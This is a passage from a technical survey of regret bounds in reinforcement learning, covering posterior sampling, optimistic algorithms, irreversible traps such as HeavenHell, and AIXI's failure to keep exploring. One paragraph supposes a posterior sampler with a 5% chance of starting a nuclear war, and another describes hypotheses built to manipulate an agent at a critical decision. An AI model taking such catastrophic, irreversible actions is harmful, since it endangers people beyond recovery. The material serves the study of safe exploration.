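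It remains to bound the estimation error. After $n$ tries of an action in a state, the estimated transition probabilities are off by a total of about $\sqrt{S/n}$. A wrong transition costs at most $\tau$, since no more reward than that is available before the reset. The agent pays this error at every visit, and $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt n$ is at most $2\sqrt n$. There are $SA$ pairs of states and actions, and the sum is largest when they share the $T$ visits equally, which makes it $2\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $\tau\sqrt S$ gives Bayesian regret of order

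$$\tau S\sqrt{AT},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. The argument also needs $M_k$ to resemble the data, and here Osband and colleagues use the lemma a second time: $M_k$ falls outside the range of plausible estimates exactly as often as $M^*$ does. For the same episodic setting, Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, improved the rate to $\tau\sqrt{SAT}$.

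### What the resets assume

The 2013 bound holds for any prior, even one that gives weight to MDPs with traps, because the resets undo the agent's mistakes. It therefore doesn't show that PSRL can cope with permanent ones. Suppose HeavenHell has prior weight 0.4 and its mirror image 0.6, and each episode lasts 20 steps. The agent's first draw is wrong with probability $2\times0.4\times0.6=0.48$, and if it is wrong, the agent loses 20 units of reward. After the first episode the agent knows which MDP it is in, so its Bayesian regret is $0.48\times20=9.6$ however many episodes follow. Without resets, the same agent would lose an average of 0.48 per step forever.

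Assuming episodic resets is therefore much like assuming ergodicity, because both let the agent recover from mistakes, but with resets the agent doesn't have to find its own way back. Kosoy's later variant of PSRL hands risky actions to a mentor in an attempt to work without resets.

Osband and colleagues also derive a guarantee that holds for any family of MDPs with positive prior probability, not just on average over the whole prior. If the true MDP is in the family, $\text{Regret}/T^\alpha$ goes to zero in probability for every $\alpha$ above one half. As with Hutter's theorem, the proof divides by the family's prior probability, so the guarantee may take very long to become useful when that probability is small.

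### Optimism as the yardstick without resets

In an MDP that never resets, theorists compare the agent's total reward over $T$ steps with $T$ times the best long-run average reward. The standard reference point is UCRL2, a non-Bayesian algorithm based on optimism, from *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010). UCRL2 keeps the set of all MDPs that are statistically compatible with the data, finds the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows the best policy for it. It recomputes the policy whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

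The set of compatible MDPs very probably contains the true one, so the promised average is at least as high as the true optimum. If the policy earns what the optimistic MDP promised, there is no regret. If it earns less, the agent has just gathered data about the transitions it misjudged. A misjudged transition can leave the agent in a bad region, but in an MDP with diameter $D$ it can get out again in about $D$ steps. For any $\delta$, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret is at most

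$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$$

in every communicating MDP. This is a worst-case bound, and the agent does not need to know $D$. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ in all MDPs of a given size and diameter, provided that $S$ and $A$ are at least 10 and that $D$ and $T$ are large enough.

For $S=10$, $A=4$ and $D=20$, the upper bound without constants and logarithms is $DS\sqrt{AT}=400\sqrt T$, or $400/\sqrt T$ per step. This is 0.4 per step after a million steps and 0.04 after a hundred million. But with the factor of 34 and the logarithm included, and $\delta=0.05$, the per-step bound stays above 1, the largest possible loss per step, until about 4.7 billion steps.

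The simplified bound is proportional to the diameter $D$. After a hundred million steps, it is $0.002D$ per step, which reaches 1 when $D=500$. An MDP in which escape from some bad state takes 500 steps on average is still ergodic, but the bound doesn't exclude any outcome until the agent has run for more than a hundred million steps. If escape is impossible, $D$ is infinite and so is the bound, for every $T$.

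An infinite bound does not prove that learning fails, because the diameter can be infinite whether or not the agent risks a lasting loss. The one-way starting state C makes it infinite but is harmless, while the fork in HeavenHell also makes it infinite and the loss there is permanent.

### Removing the resets from PSRL

PSRL seemed to work well without resets. Osband and colleagues tested it in RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which swimming left always succeeds and leads to a small reward, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps without resets, PSRL's total regret was 106 and UCRL2's was 3,640.

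Proving a bound for this setting was harder. If an agent divides its experience into artificial episodes of fixed length $\tau$, it may lose some reward each time it changes policy, and these losses then add up to linear regret. If the episodes are too short, the agent may also never reach the states that matter. UCRL2 avoids both problems by making its episodes longer as data accumulate. In 2015 Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári published a regret bound for a version of PSRL that does the same.

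Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, found an error in the proof. The lemma holds at the start of an episode. But if the episode's length depends on the data, the fact that it is still running is evidence about the true MDP, and the sample drawn at the start does not reflect that evidence.

A version of their counterexample has one state, one action and a reward that is either always 0 or always 1, with equal odds. Suppose the first episode ends after one step if the reward was 0 and continues if it was 1. At step 2, an agent whose reward was 0 has a new sample, which correctly predicts 0. An agent whose reward was 1 still has its first sample, drawn before it saw any reward, which predicts 1/2 on average. The sampled reward at step 2 therefore averages 1/4, while the true reward averages 1/2. The 2015 proof needed these averages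 to be equal at every step. UCRL2 does not have this problem, because its optimistic estimate of the average reward is at least the true optimum whenever the true MDP is in the set, however the episode ends. Osband and Van Roy concluded that the 2015 theorem might still be true but was only a conjecture.

Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, repaired the argument with an extra stopping rule. In their algorithm, TSDE, an episode ends when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, or when the episode has lasted one step longer than the previous one. The second rule gives each episode a maximum length that is known when it starts. The actual length depends on later data, so the proof replaces it with this maximum, and the lemma applies again. The replacement adds at most one unit of reward per episode to the regret bound.

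Each change of policy adds at most the bias span $H$ to the regret, since that is the most by which one state can be worse than another. Short episodes would mean many changes, so the proof also bounds the number of episodes. TSDE has at most $\sqrt{2SAT\log T}$ of them, or about 33,000 in the first million steps of the example. Estimation error again contributes the largest term, and the total Bayesian regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$.

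*Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022) removes the difficulty with an algorithm called Continuing PSRL. At each step, the agent draws a new MDP with a fixed probability $1-\gamma$, regardless of what it has seen, so the length of an episode carries no information about the environment. Between draws, the agent follows the policy that is best for the sampled MDP under the discount factor $\gamma$. This discount factor suits the random episode length because an episode continues for another step with probability $\gamma$, which makes its expected total reward equal to the expected discounted reward.

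With a constant $\gamma$, regret per step does not vanish. Xu and colleagues set $1-\gamma=\sqrt{SA/T}$, so the agent in the example makes a new draw about every 158 steps for $T=10^6$ and every 1,581 steps for $T=10^8$. If the agent does not know $T$, it can raise $\gamma$ each time the number of steps it has taken doubles. The Bayesian regret is of order $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$, where $\tau$ is now the reward averaging time, a bound on the difference between a policy's expected total reward and its long-run average reward times the number of steps. For an optimal policy, this is essentially the bias span. The algorithm keeps no visit counts, so it also suits environments where the agent seldom sees the same state twice.

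### Priors that come too close to a trap

Both repairs restrict the prior to weakly communicating MDPs whose bias spans, or averaging times, share a single finite upper bound. This bound must exist for the theorem to hold, but the agent doesn't need to know its value.

Fruit and colleagues argue that most priors used in practice violate this condition. Their example has two states, with rewards 0 and 1, and a single action that switches between them with unknown probability $\theta$. For any $\theta$ above zero, the MDP is ergodic and its bias span is $1/(2\theta)$, which is 50 for $\theta=0.01$ and 5,000 for $\theta=0.0001$. A prior that spreads its weight over all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 therefore puts no upper limit on the span, even though it gives no weight to $\theta=0$, where the agent can't leave either state. The averaging time, $1/(4\theta)$, is also unbounded.

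The Dirichlet distribution, the usual prior for unknown transition probabilities, very probably has the same flaw. Fruit and colleagues conjecture that TSDE's proof cannot cover such priors without major changes. A prior over finitely many weakly communicating MDPs avoids the problem, because the largest of their spans bounds the rest. The flaw limits the theory's practical use but is not evidence that the algorithms perform badly, since the RiverSwim tests used Dirichlet priors.

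Worst-case guarantees for posterior sampling usually require further assumptions or a modified algorithm. Gopalan and Mannor assume that the agent keeps returning to some particular state whatever policy it follows, which acts as a natural reset. Agrawal and Jia combine posterior sampling with optimism and require a finite diameter.

### Unreachable states

Optimistic learners also waste time on unreachable states in problems other than Mountain Car. Fruit and colleagues tested UCRL2 in a standard taxi problem with 500 states, each a combination of the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. The taxi can never reach 100 of these states, and UCRL2's regret grew linearly.

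Their algorithm, TUCRL, treats unseen states as unreachable by an action once the agent has tried that action in a state more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times by step $t$ without reaching any new state. In the example, this takes 158 tries at step $10^6$. The threshold rises with $t$, so the agent reconsiders the transition at longer and longer intervals in case it exists but is rare. The worst-case regret is at most of order $D_CS_C\sqrt{AT}$, plus a term that hardly grows with $T$, where $D_C$ and $S_C$ are the diameter and the number of states of the communicating part.

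TUCRL also works in multichain MDPs, where some states may be unreachable, but only if the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. This condition rules out HeavenHell. TUCRL therefore offers no protection against states the agent can enter but not leave.

An agent that does not know whether a better state is reachable may have to accept higher regret or take very long to find it. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, while an uncertain one gives no reward but leads, with probability $\varepsilon$, to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. If $\varepsilon=0$, each try of the uncertain action loses 1/2, so an agent that limits its regret to $\ln T$ can make only $2\ln T$ tries. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, the same agent needs about 100 tries to find the better state, which it reaches only when $\ln T=50$, after about $5\times10^{21}$ steps. An agent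 that accepts regret of $\sqrt T$ makes 100 tries within 2,500 steps.

Fruit and colleagues prove in general that, without prior knowledge, no algorithm can both have logarithmic regret when $\varepsilon=0$ and learn within a time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is positive. An agent that knows a limit on the bias span can achieve logarithmic regret, because it can ignore any exit so rare that the bias span would exceed the limit. For an agent that doesn't know such a limit, they prefer regret of order $\sqrt T$, although it grows faster than $\ln T$, because the alternative is linear regret for an exponentially long time.

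### The best current rates

Theorists have tried to replace $D$ with the bias span $H$, which stays finite in every weakly communicating MDP. Fruit and colleagues suspected in 2018 that this was impossible for an agent that does not know $H$. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) showed that it is possible, with a polynomial-time algorithm whose worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, matching the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm estimates differences in bias as it runs and caps them at $T^{1/5}$, which exceeds any fixed span when $T$ is large enough. This avoids measuring $H$, which can take arbitrarily many samples.

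Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) calculate in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that Boone and Zhang's algorithm reaches the optimal rate only when $T$ is at least $H^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$. With $H=20$, $S=10$ and $A=4$, that is about $10^{65}$ steps. Their own algorithm, FOCUS, needs $H^2S^3A$ steps, or 1.6 million. If the agent knows $H$, it needs only $HS^3A$, or 80,000. After a hundred million steps, $\sqrt{HSAT}$ comes to 0.003 per step, compared with 0.04 for the UCRL2 bound (again without constants and logarithms).

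Zamir and colleagues prove that the part of the regret that does not grow with $\sqrt T$ must in general scale with $H^2$ if the agent doesn't know the span, but can scale with $H$ if it does. In a deterministic MDP, the regret of FOCUS with a known span hardly grows with $T$.

| Algorithm | Order of regret | Kind of bound | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRL, Osband and colleagues | $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$ | Bayesian | Reset every $\tau$ steps |
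| UCRL2, Jaksch and colleagues | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ | Worst-case | Finite diameter |
| TSDE, Ouyang and colleagues | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | Bayesian | Prior only on weakly communicating MDPs with span at most $H$ |
| Continuing PSRL, Xu and colleagues | $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$ | Bayesian | Prior only on weakly communicating MDPs with averaging time at most $\tau$ |
| TUCRL, Fruit and colleagues | $D_CS_C\sqrt{AT}$ | Worst-case | Start in the communicating part |
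| PMEVI-DT, Boone and Zhang | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | Worst-case | Weakly communicating, $T\ge H^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ |
| FOCUS, Zamir and colleagues | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | Worst-case | Weakly communicating, $T\ge H^2S^3A$ |

These rates describe the hardest MDP for each $T$. In one fixed communicating MDP, regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$ once the agent has enough data to tell the best policy from the second best. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* gives the smallest possible factor multiplying the logarithm, $K(M)$, for any learner that does reasonably well in all such MDPs. Such a bound had been known since the 1980s, but only for MDPs that are ergodic under every policy. Later in 2025, *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* presented a single algorithm that attains $K(M)\log T$ to first order in every communicating MDP.

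Zamir and colleagues also bound $\gamma$-regret, without any assumption about reachability. At each step, $\gamma$-regret compares the agent's reward with $(1-\gamma)V^*_\gamma(s_t)$, where $V^*_\gamma(s_t)$ is the best discounted total reward available from the agent's current state $s_t$. It can be sublinear in any finite MDP because it ignores rewards the agent can no longer reach, which is also why an agent in hell can be asymptotically optimal. An agent that goes the wrong way in HeavenHell has a total $\gamma$-regret of 1 but an ordinary regret of $T$. Jaksch and colleagues had already objected to a similar measure because, with $\gamma=0$, an agent scores perfectly by taking the best immediate reward, even if it never goes where the large rewards are.

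In a weakly communicating MDP, however, a bound on $\gamma$-regret also gives a bound on ordinary regret. The two regrets differ by at most $(1-\gamma)T$ times the span of $V^*_\gamma$, and that span is at most $2H$. With $\gamma=1-1/T$, they therefore differ by at most $2H$, however long the agent runs. In HeavenHell, the span is $1/(1-\gamma)=T$ for the same $\gamma$, so the bound on the difference is $T$, the largest regret possible.

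## One irreversible choice that no learner can get right in every environment

An agent that knows it is in HeavenHell goes left, to heaven, and has no regret. But if the mirror image, where heaven lies to the right, is also possible, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret in both, however much computing power it has. Hutter used such a pair of environments in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) to show that no single agent, including his own Bayesian agent, can do well in every environment.

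### The proof

Let $q$ be the probability that the learner goes left at the first step. It has seen nothing yet, so $q$ is the same in both environments. The best policy earns 1 per step in each, so after $m$ steps the learner's regret is

$$(1-q)\,m\ \text{ in HeavenHell},\qquad q\,m\ \text{ in the mirror image}.$$

The two regrets add up to $m$ whatever $q$ is, so regret is at least $m/2$, and therefore linear, in at least one of the environments. In Leike's version the learner does not randomise, and its regret is $m$ in one environment and 0 in the other.

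The first reward reveals which environment the learner is in, but by then the learner can no longer use the information. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) describes a contrasting class of environments, in which exactly one of many possible outputs is right and the agent can keep trying. With $2^{20}$ possible outputs, it may have to try more than a million, but after that it makes no more mistakes and its loss per step goes to zero. The agent at the fork lacks only one bit of information, compared with 20 here, but it gets that bit only after making an irreversible choice.

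Letting the learner wait instead of choosing doesn't reduce its total regret across the two environments. Suppose waiting gives a reward of 0.5 per step. While the learner waits, it sees the same thing in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. At every step, its expected rewards in the two environments add up to 1, because waiting gives 0.5 in each and a choice gives 1 in one and 0 in the other. The best policies for the two environments collect a total of $2m$, so the two regrets again add up to $m$. A learner that waits forever has a regret of $m/2$ in each environment. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe the general dilemma: an untried action could lead to paradise, so the agent can't neglect it, but it could also lead to disaster, so the agent can't risk it.

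The same factor of one half appears when the agent is unsure of its goal rather than of what its actions do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that if the set of possible reward functions is large enough and the agent has no way to learn which is the true one, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case. This happens, for example, when the agent must make an irreversible decision early on. The theorem measures the loss as a proportion because multiplying all rewards by ten would also multiply ordinary regret by ten.

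### What a good prior can do

A Bayesian agent has a reason to prefer one direction. If it gives HeavenHell prior weight $p$, its Bayesian regret per step is

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q.$$

This is linear in $q$, so its minimum is $\min(p,1-p)$, reached at $q=0$ or $q=1$. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* points out that when both environments are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $T/2$ after $T$ steps, even if the agent knows everything about the problem except which choice leads to heaven.

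With $p=0.99$, the Bayes-optimal agent goes left and still loses 0.01 per step on average, or 10,000 units of reward over a million steps. Its regret per step never shrinks. A posterior sampler loses more, 0.0198 per step on average, because it draws the wrong environment with probability $2\times0.99\times0.01$.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits expected regret into the agent's shortfall compared with the best policy for the mixture, and the irreducible regret, which is how much worse that policy does than an agent that knows which environment it is in. Here, the posterior sampler's loss consists of a shortfall of 0.0098 and an irreducible regret of 0.01. Better planning can remove the shortfall, but the irreducible regret remains unless the agent gets information before it chooses. In a finite class of ergodic MDPs, by contrast, Hutter's theorem implies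 that the irreducible regret per step goes to zero as $m$ grows.

Adjusting the weights does not help either. According to a theorem in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, if a prior gives positive weight to every environment in a countable class, Bayesian regret goes to zero exactly when regret goes to zero in every environment of the class. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the average loss by a factor of fifty, but the prior stays unlearnable, meaning that no algorithm has vanishing Bayesian regret under it. Only $p=0$ or $p=1$ would make it learnable, because the agent would then already know which environment it is in.

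The same post states that a countable class is learnable if all its finite subsets are. This holds because some finite subset has nearly all of the prior weight, the same reason that applies to infinite classes in Hutter's theorem. Every unlearnable countable class therefore contains a finite set of environments that no learner can handle together. HeavenHell and its mirror image are one such set, and the class of all computable environments contains both, so it is unlearnable.

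### Traps with a warning

A prior can include traps and still be learnable. Put the signpost back at the fork, and let the agent read it as often as it likes before choosing. Each reading takes one step, pays nothing and independently points towards heaven four times in five. The agent takes $n$ readings and goes where most of them point. The probability that the majority is wrong is at most $0.8^n$, so in either environment

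$$R_m\le n+0.8^n\,m.$$

For a million steps, 62 readings bring the second term below 1, and the total regret is less than 63. For a billion steps, 93 readings are enough. Regret grows only with the logarithm of $m$, so the loss per step goes to zero in both environments. Hell still has no exit, but the agent can now learn about the danger without entering it.

This works only if the agent can be sure that the test is safe. There might also be a third environment, in which heaven lies to the left and approaching the signpost leads to hell. Suppose the prior gives this environment a weight of 0.01 and divides the rest equally between the other two. An agent that reads the signpost then loses everything in the third environment, or 0.01 per step on average. An agent that goes left or right without reading loses about half. Reading is still the best policy, but its loss no longer vanishes, so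 adding one unlikely environment has made the prior unlearnable.

### What counts as a hypothesis

In a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, a forum post by Appel, Kosoy points out that whether an agent faces a trap depends on how it divides its uncertainty. Her example has two actions. A leads to heaven with probability 0.7 and otherwise to hell, while B leads to each with probability 0.5. If this is a single environment with random outcomes, A is the better choice. An agent that takes A has no regret even if it ends up in hell, because an agent that knew these odds would also have taken A.

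Now describe the same situation as a mixture of environments without chance, in each of which the destination of both actions is already settled. If the two destinations are independent, there are four such environments:

| A leads to | B leads to | Prior weight | Loss per step from A | Loss per step from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven | Heaven | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Heaven | Hell | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
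| Hell | Heaven | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| Hell | Hell | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Taking A now has a Bayesian regret of 0.15 per step, and the class is unlearnable. Taking A is still Bayes-optimal, with an expected reward of 0.7, but it is now compared with an agent that knows the outcome and earns 0.85, instead of one that knows only the odds and earns 0.7. Learnability therefore depends on the choice of hypotheses, while the Bayes-optimal policy depends only on the mixture.

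Kosoy gives two examples from physics. In the first, quantum events only look random and a deeper theory could predict them. A strategy that seems optimal to someone who knows quantum theory might then look suicidal to someone who knows the deeper theory. In the second, the only way to escape the heat death of the universe is to make the vacuum collapse in a controlled way. How to do this safely depends on which of several possible kinds of vacuum we live in, and the experiments that would settle it might set off an uncontrolled collapse. We face a trap if each kind of vacuum is a separate hypothesis, but if some theory gives the probability of each, there is a well-defined best strategy. She concludes that nobody can realistically promise an agent that will almost certainly cope with every trap, but that we can realistically aim for one that acts optimally given our own beliefs.

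### The cost of computing the answer

Even this aim may be computationally intractable. In a comment on Appel's post, Kosoy wrote that she thought posterior sampling over finitely many finite MDPs takes polynomial time but computing the Bayes-optimal policy does not, though she was "not 100% sure". Elsewhere she states outright that Bayes-optimality is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses. If so, no algorithm can achieve it exactly in polynomial time unless P = NP. She considers the central question to be which natural approximations are tractable. She also states that checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard. She gives no proof of either NP-hardness claim where she states it.

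Kosoy therefore looks for kinds of learnable priors that are easy to recognise, and proposes one that she calls the "expanding safety envelope". Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe in each state if that hypothesis is true. In every state, the list must include at least one action that is optimal for an agent that looks far enough ahead. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the actions that are on the list of every hypothesis it still considers possible.
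2. It takes these actions at random until it knows how they behave in the part of the environment where it ends up. If it reaches a state with no such action, the procedure fails.
3. It discards the hypotheses that don't fit what it has learned. More actions may now be on every remaining list, so it returns to the first step.

At the fork with a signpost, the list of safe actions for HeavenHell contains "read" and "left", and the list for its mirror image contains "read" and "right", so only "read" is on both. Reading repeatedly rules out one hypothesis, and the correct direction then becomes a known safe action. Without the signpost, the lists have nothing in common, so the procedure fails at the first step. It also fails if the agent takes seriously the environment in which reading is fatal, because the list for that hypothesis contains only "left".

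Kosoy argues that checking whether this procedure will succeed takes time polynomial in the number of hypotheses, unlike checking learnability in general. However, the lists already contain much of the knowledge the agent needs. She leaves open what regret bounds hold for such priors. She also hopes the approach will help in environments without traps, where a single very harmful but reversible mistake can determine the whole regret bound, as it does when the bound depends on the diameter. She would have the agent be optimistic only where finding out does little harm, instead of treating every unknown alike as an optimistic learner does.

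### Does the real world give warning?

How much the impossibility result matters in practice depends on how often an agent can find evidence of a real trap before entering it. Appel argues in *Musings on Exploration* that this is possible for most traps. The post opposes agents that keep trying every action, because some actions, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, are too dangerous to try. But an agent that understands something of how the world works can usually learn about the effects of such actions from other evidence. Small nuclear tests in uninhabited areas show what a large arsenal would do. If a powerful particle accelerator could make the vacuum collapse, the physics responsible would presumably show up at lower energies too.

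Appel also expects a sensible prior to give little weight to traps that leave no such clues. Such a hypothesis needs an extra law of nature that takes effect only when the agent performs one particular action. If describing the law takes 20 bits, a prior that halves the weight for every bit makes this hypothesis about a million times less likely than the same one without the law. Such a prior should keep the agent from avoiding harmless actions as possible traps. The prior still isn't learnable, though, because the weight on these traps is above zero.

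Kosoy replied that some simple hypotheses escape this penalty. These are hypotheses designed to predict well until a critical decision and then manipulate the agent, a problem she calls acausal attack. Earlier evidence doesn't help at that point, because the hypothesis has been right about everything so far. Her remedy is for the agent to delegate that particular decision to someone it can trust.

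In an online discussion of her research agenda, Kosoy suggested that humanity avoids traps mainly because its environment is fairly forgiving. A single person or small group can seldom lead everyone into a trap, and large numbers of people seldom adopt an unusual policy at once. Human history would then resemble learning with resets, with each life as an episode. She also pointed out that in billions of years evolution has never produced a gene that wiped out all life. This is weak evidence, since nobody would be here to discuss it if evolution had.

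A critic objected that people avoid traps by thinking. The critic argued that nobody learned about nuclear war by trial and error, and that governments restricted CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, because of scientific understanding that no one could acquire alone in a lifetime. Kosoy answered that governments acted on CFCs only once some of the damage was visible, so the case is weak evidence about dangers that people must handle correctly the first time. She added that she meant exploring each layer of reality safely, using knowledge gained from the layers before it, rather than blind trial and error. For example, if a cautious first policy has at most a one-in-a-million chance of falling into a trap at each step, the total risk after a thousand steps is at most one in a thousand, and the agent may by then know enough to try something bolder.

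The critic found this an interesting assumption but would not trust an algorithm that depends on it. A posterior sampler that assigns 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial would have a 5% chance of starting one each time it samples a hypothesis. Kosoy expected the agent to discard that hypothesis before acting on it, but she had only sketched a procedure for this.

The critic suggested several features of the world that might provide the warnings: physical laws are the same everywhere, most effects of a local action stay local and die away, and small things often behave like large ones, as a city behaves like a nation. Kosoy thought the list reasonable but noted that several of the items amount to assuming that the world is effectively reversible as long as nobody disturbs it too much. That assumption is less reassuring when the agent is powerful enough to cause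 such a disturbance.

For problems like the fork, where no warning exists, the critic recommended giving up on guarantees for a broad class of environments and relying on an agent with a well-chosen fixed prior. Kosoy was reluctant because such an agent might believe that raising its left arm would send it to hell, so it would never raise the arm and never learn otherwise. She also wanted a theory that explains why intelligent agents succeed in the actual world, rather than only on average over imaginary ones. The critic answered that evolution tried many priors and kept the ones that worked.

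### Ways around the problem

No learner can guarantee sublinear regret unless we exclude pairs like HeavenHell and its mirror image or change the problem. The most common approach is to assume the agent can recover from every mistake. If hell had an exit that worked one time in ten, the agent would lose about ten units of reward after a wrong turn, and the pair would be learnable. Resets have much the same effect because they return the agent to the fork.

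Theorists can also weaken the benchmark, as asymptotic optimality does, by comparing the agent only with what is still possible from its current position. Plaut and colleagues group this approach with those that assume every error is recoverable, because it also ignores permanent losses. They consider all such approaches unsuitable when the stakes are high, since a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

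The remaining approaches give the agent information instead of assuming that every mistake is reversible. Some algorithms start with a list of catastrophic actions or a policy known to be safe. Kosoy does not regard prior knowledge as a strong assumption in itself, because somebody already has the knowledge for any task that a person can do. Getting that knowledge into the algorithm is hard because much of it is intuitive and difficult to formalize, so she finds it more attractive to involve a person in the learning process.

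At the fork, an agent can reduce its regret to zero in both environments by asking one question of a mentor who knows the way. An agent that asked at every step would never have to learn anything, so Plaut and colleagues require both the number of questions and the regret to grow more slowly than time.

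## The Bayes-optimal agent that stops exploring

The Bayes-optimal agent does best on average under its own prior, even where no learner can succeed in every environment. Hutter's AIXI is the most general agent of this kind. Its hypothesis class contains every environment that a computer program can simulate, including those with traps. The self-optimizing theorem does not cover AIXI because this class contains both HeavenHell and its mirror image.

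AIXI favours simple hypotheses. Imagine a program $p$, of length $|p|$ bits, that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. The mixture adds up the weights of all programs that print the percepts in the history $h$ when they read the actions in it:

$$\xi(h)=\sum_{p\,:\,p\text{ prints }h}2^{-|p|}.$$

AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under $\xi$. No real computer can calculate this expectation exactly.

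*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. No agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, but others may do better in a particular environment. The paper also explains that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, and that it stops exploring once it is certain enough. However, AIXI can be certain enough to stop and still be wrong.

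### Giving up on an untested action

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was at least weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the fraction of time it spends making mistakes would shrink to zero. Orseau disproved this in 2010 in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors*. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) write in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that the result holds for every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments, and that the key step is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising because people usually assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration against exploitation in a principled way.

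*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example in which an agent has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The doubtful action gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to 0 forever and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each $i=0,1,2,\dots$. The discount factor is 0.9, so the current step carries a tenth of the total discount weight.

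At step 0, an agent that never explores expects a value of 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries the doubtful action once, keeps to it if it pays and otherwise returns to the safe action for good. The try succeeds with probability 1/4 and gives a value of 1. If it fails, the agent gets nothing for one step and 1/2 afterwards. The expected value is

$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875,$$

so the Bayes-optimal agent explores at the start.

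Now suppose that the agent tries the doubtful action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every $i$ up to 100. The remaining values of $i$ had a total prior weight of 1/204, compared with 1/2 for "never", so the posterior probability of "never" is 102/103. If the action never pays, another try is worth at most $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. If it does pay at some point, the try is worth at most 1. Its expected value is therefore at most

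$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455,$$

which is less than the 0.5 from the safe action. Waiting doesn't change the calculation, because the safe action gives no evidence about the doubtful one. The agent never tries it again.

If the doubtful action starts to yield a reward of 1 at step 200, the agent still receives only 1/2 per step forever, so it is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. The agent can stop trying the action well before step 100, since the same bound falls below 0.5 after a failure at any step from 9 onwards.

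The agent in this example could switch at any time, and a failed try loses it one step's reward, so nothing here is irreversible. It gives up because its horizon is fixed, as with the two levers under geometric discounting. With discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, an agent that failed at step 100 would prefer another try to giving up for good once it reached step 204.

### Hidden rewards that take longer and longer to find

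A lengthening horizon does not make the agent strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, where a reward may become available only after a long run of apparently bad actions. Lattimore and Hutter use this possibility to prove that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class.

Suppose that "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can still go down now and then, but eventually it must stop going down many times in a row. For $\gamma=0.99$, the next 29 steps hold about a quarter of the remaining discount weight. Going down on all of them lowers the value from 1/2 to at most 3/8, so after some step $T$ the policy never goes down 29 times in a row.

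Lattimore and Hutter then construct a second environment, identical to the first except that once the agent completes a full stretch of going down after step $T$, every later "down" earns a reward of 1. The policy never completes such a stretch, so it receives the same rewards in both environments and behaves the same way. Its value in the second environment is at most 1/2, while the best available value is at least 3/4, and this gap of at least 1/4 persists indefinitely.

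With discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, no agent can achieve even weak asymptotic optimality in the wider class of environments, although this kind of discounting makes the Bayes-optimal agent succeed in ergodic MDPs. Steps $t$ to $2t$ hold about half of the remaining weight, so an agent that keeps testing for rewards that take that long to reach loses too much reward, and one that stops testing may miss them.

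Under geometric discounting, an agent that explores deliberately can do better than AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly asymptotically optimal agent for deterministic computable environments, though no computer can run it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents a randomised agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal when its horizon is bounded. Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Because its exploration is random, no one can design an environment around a known step after which Inq stops exploring.

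### A prior that no data correct

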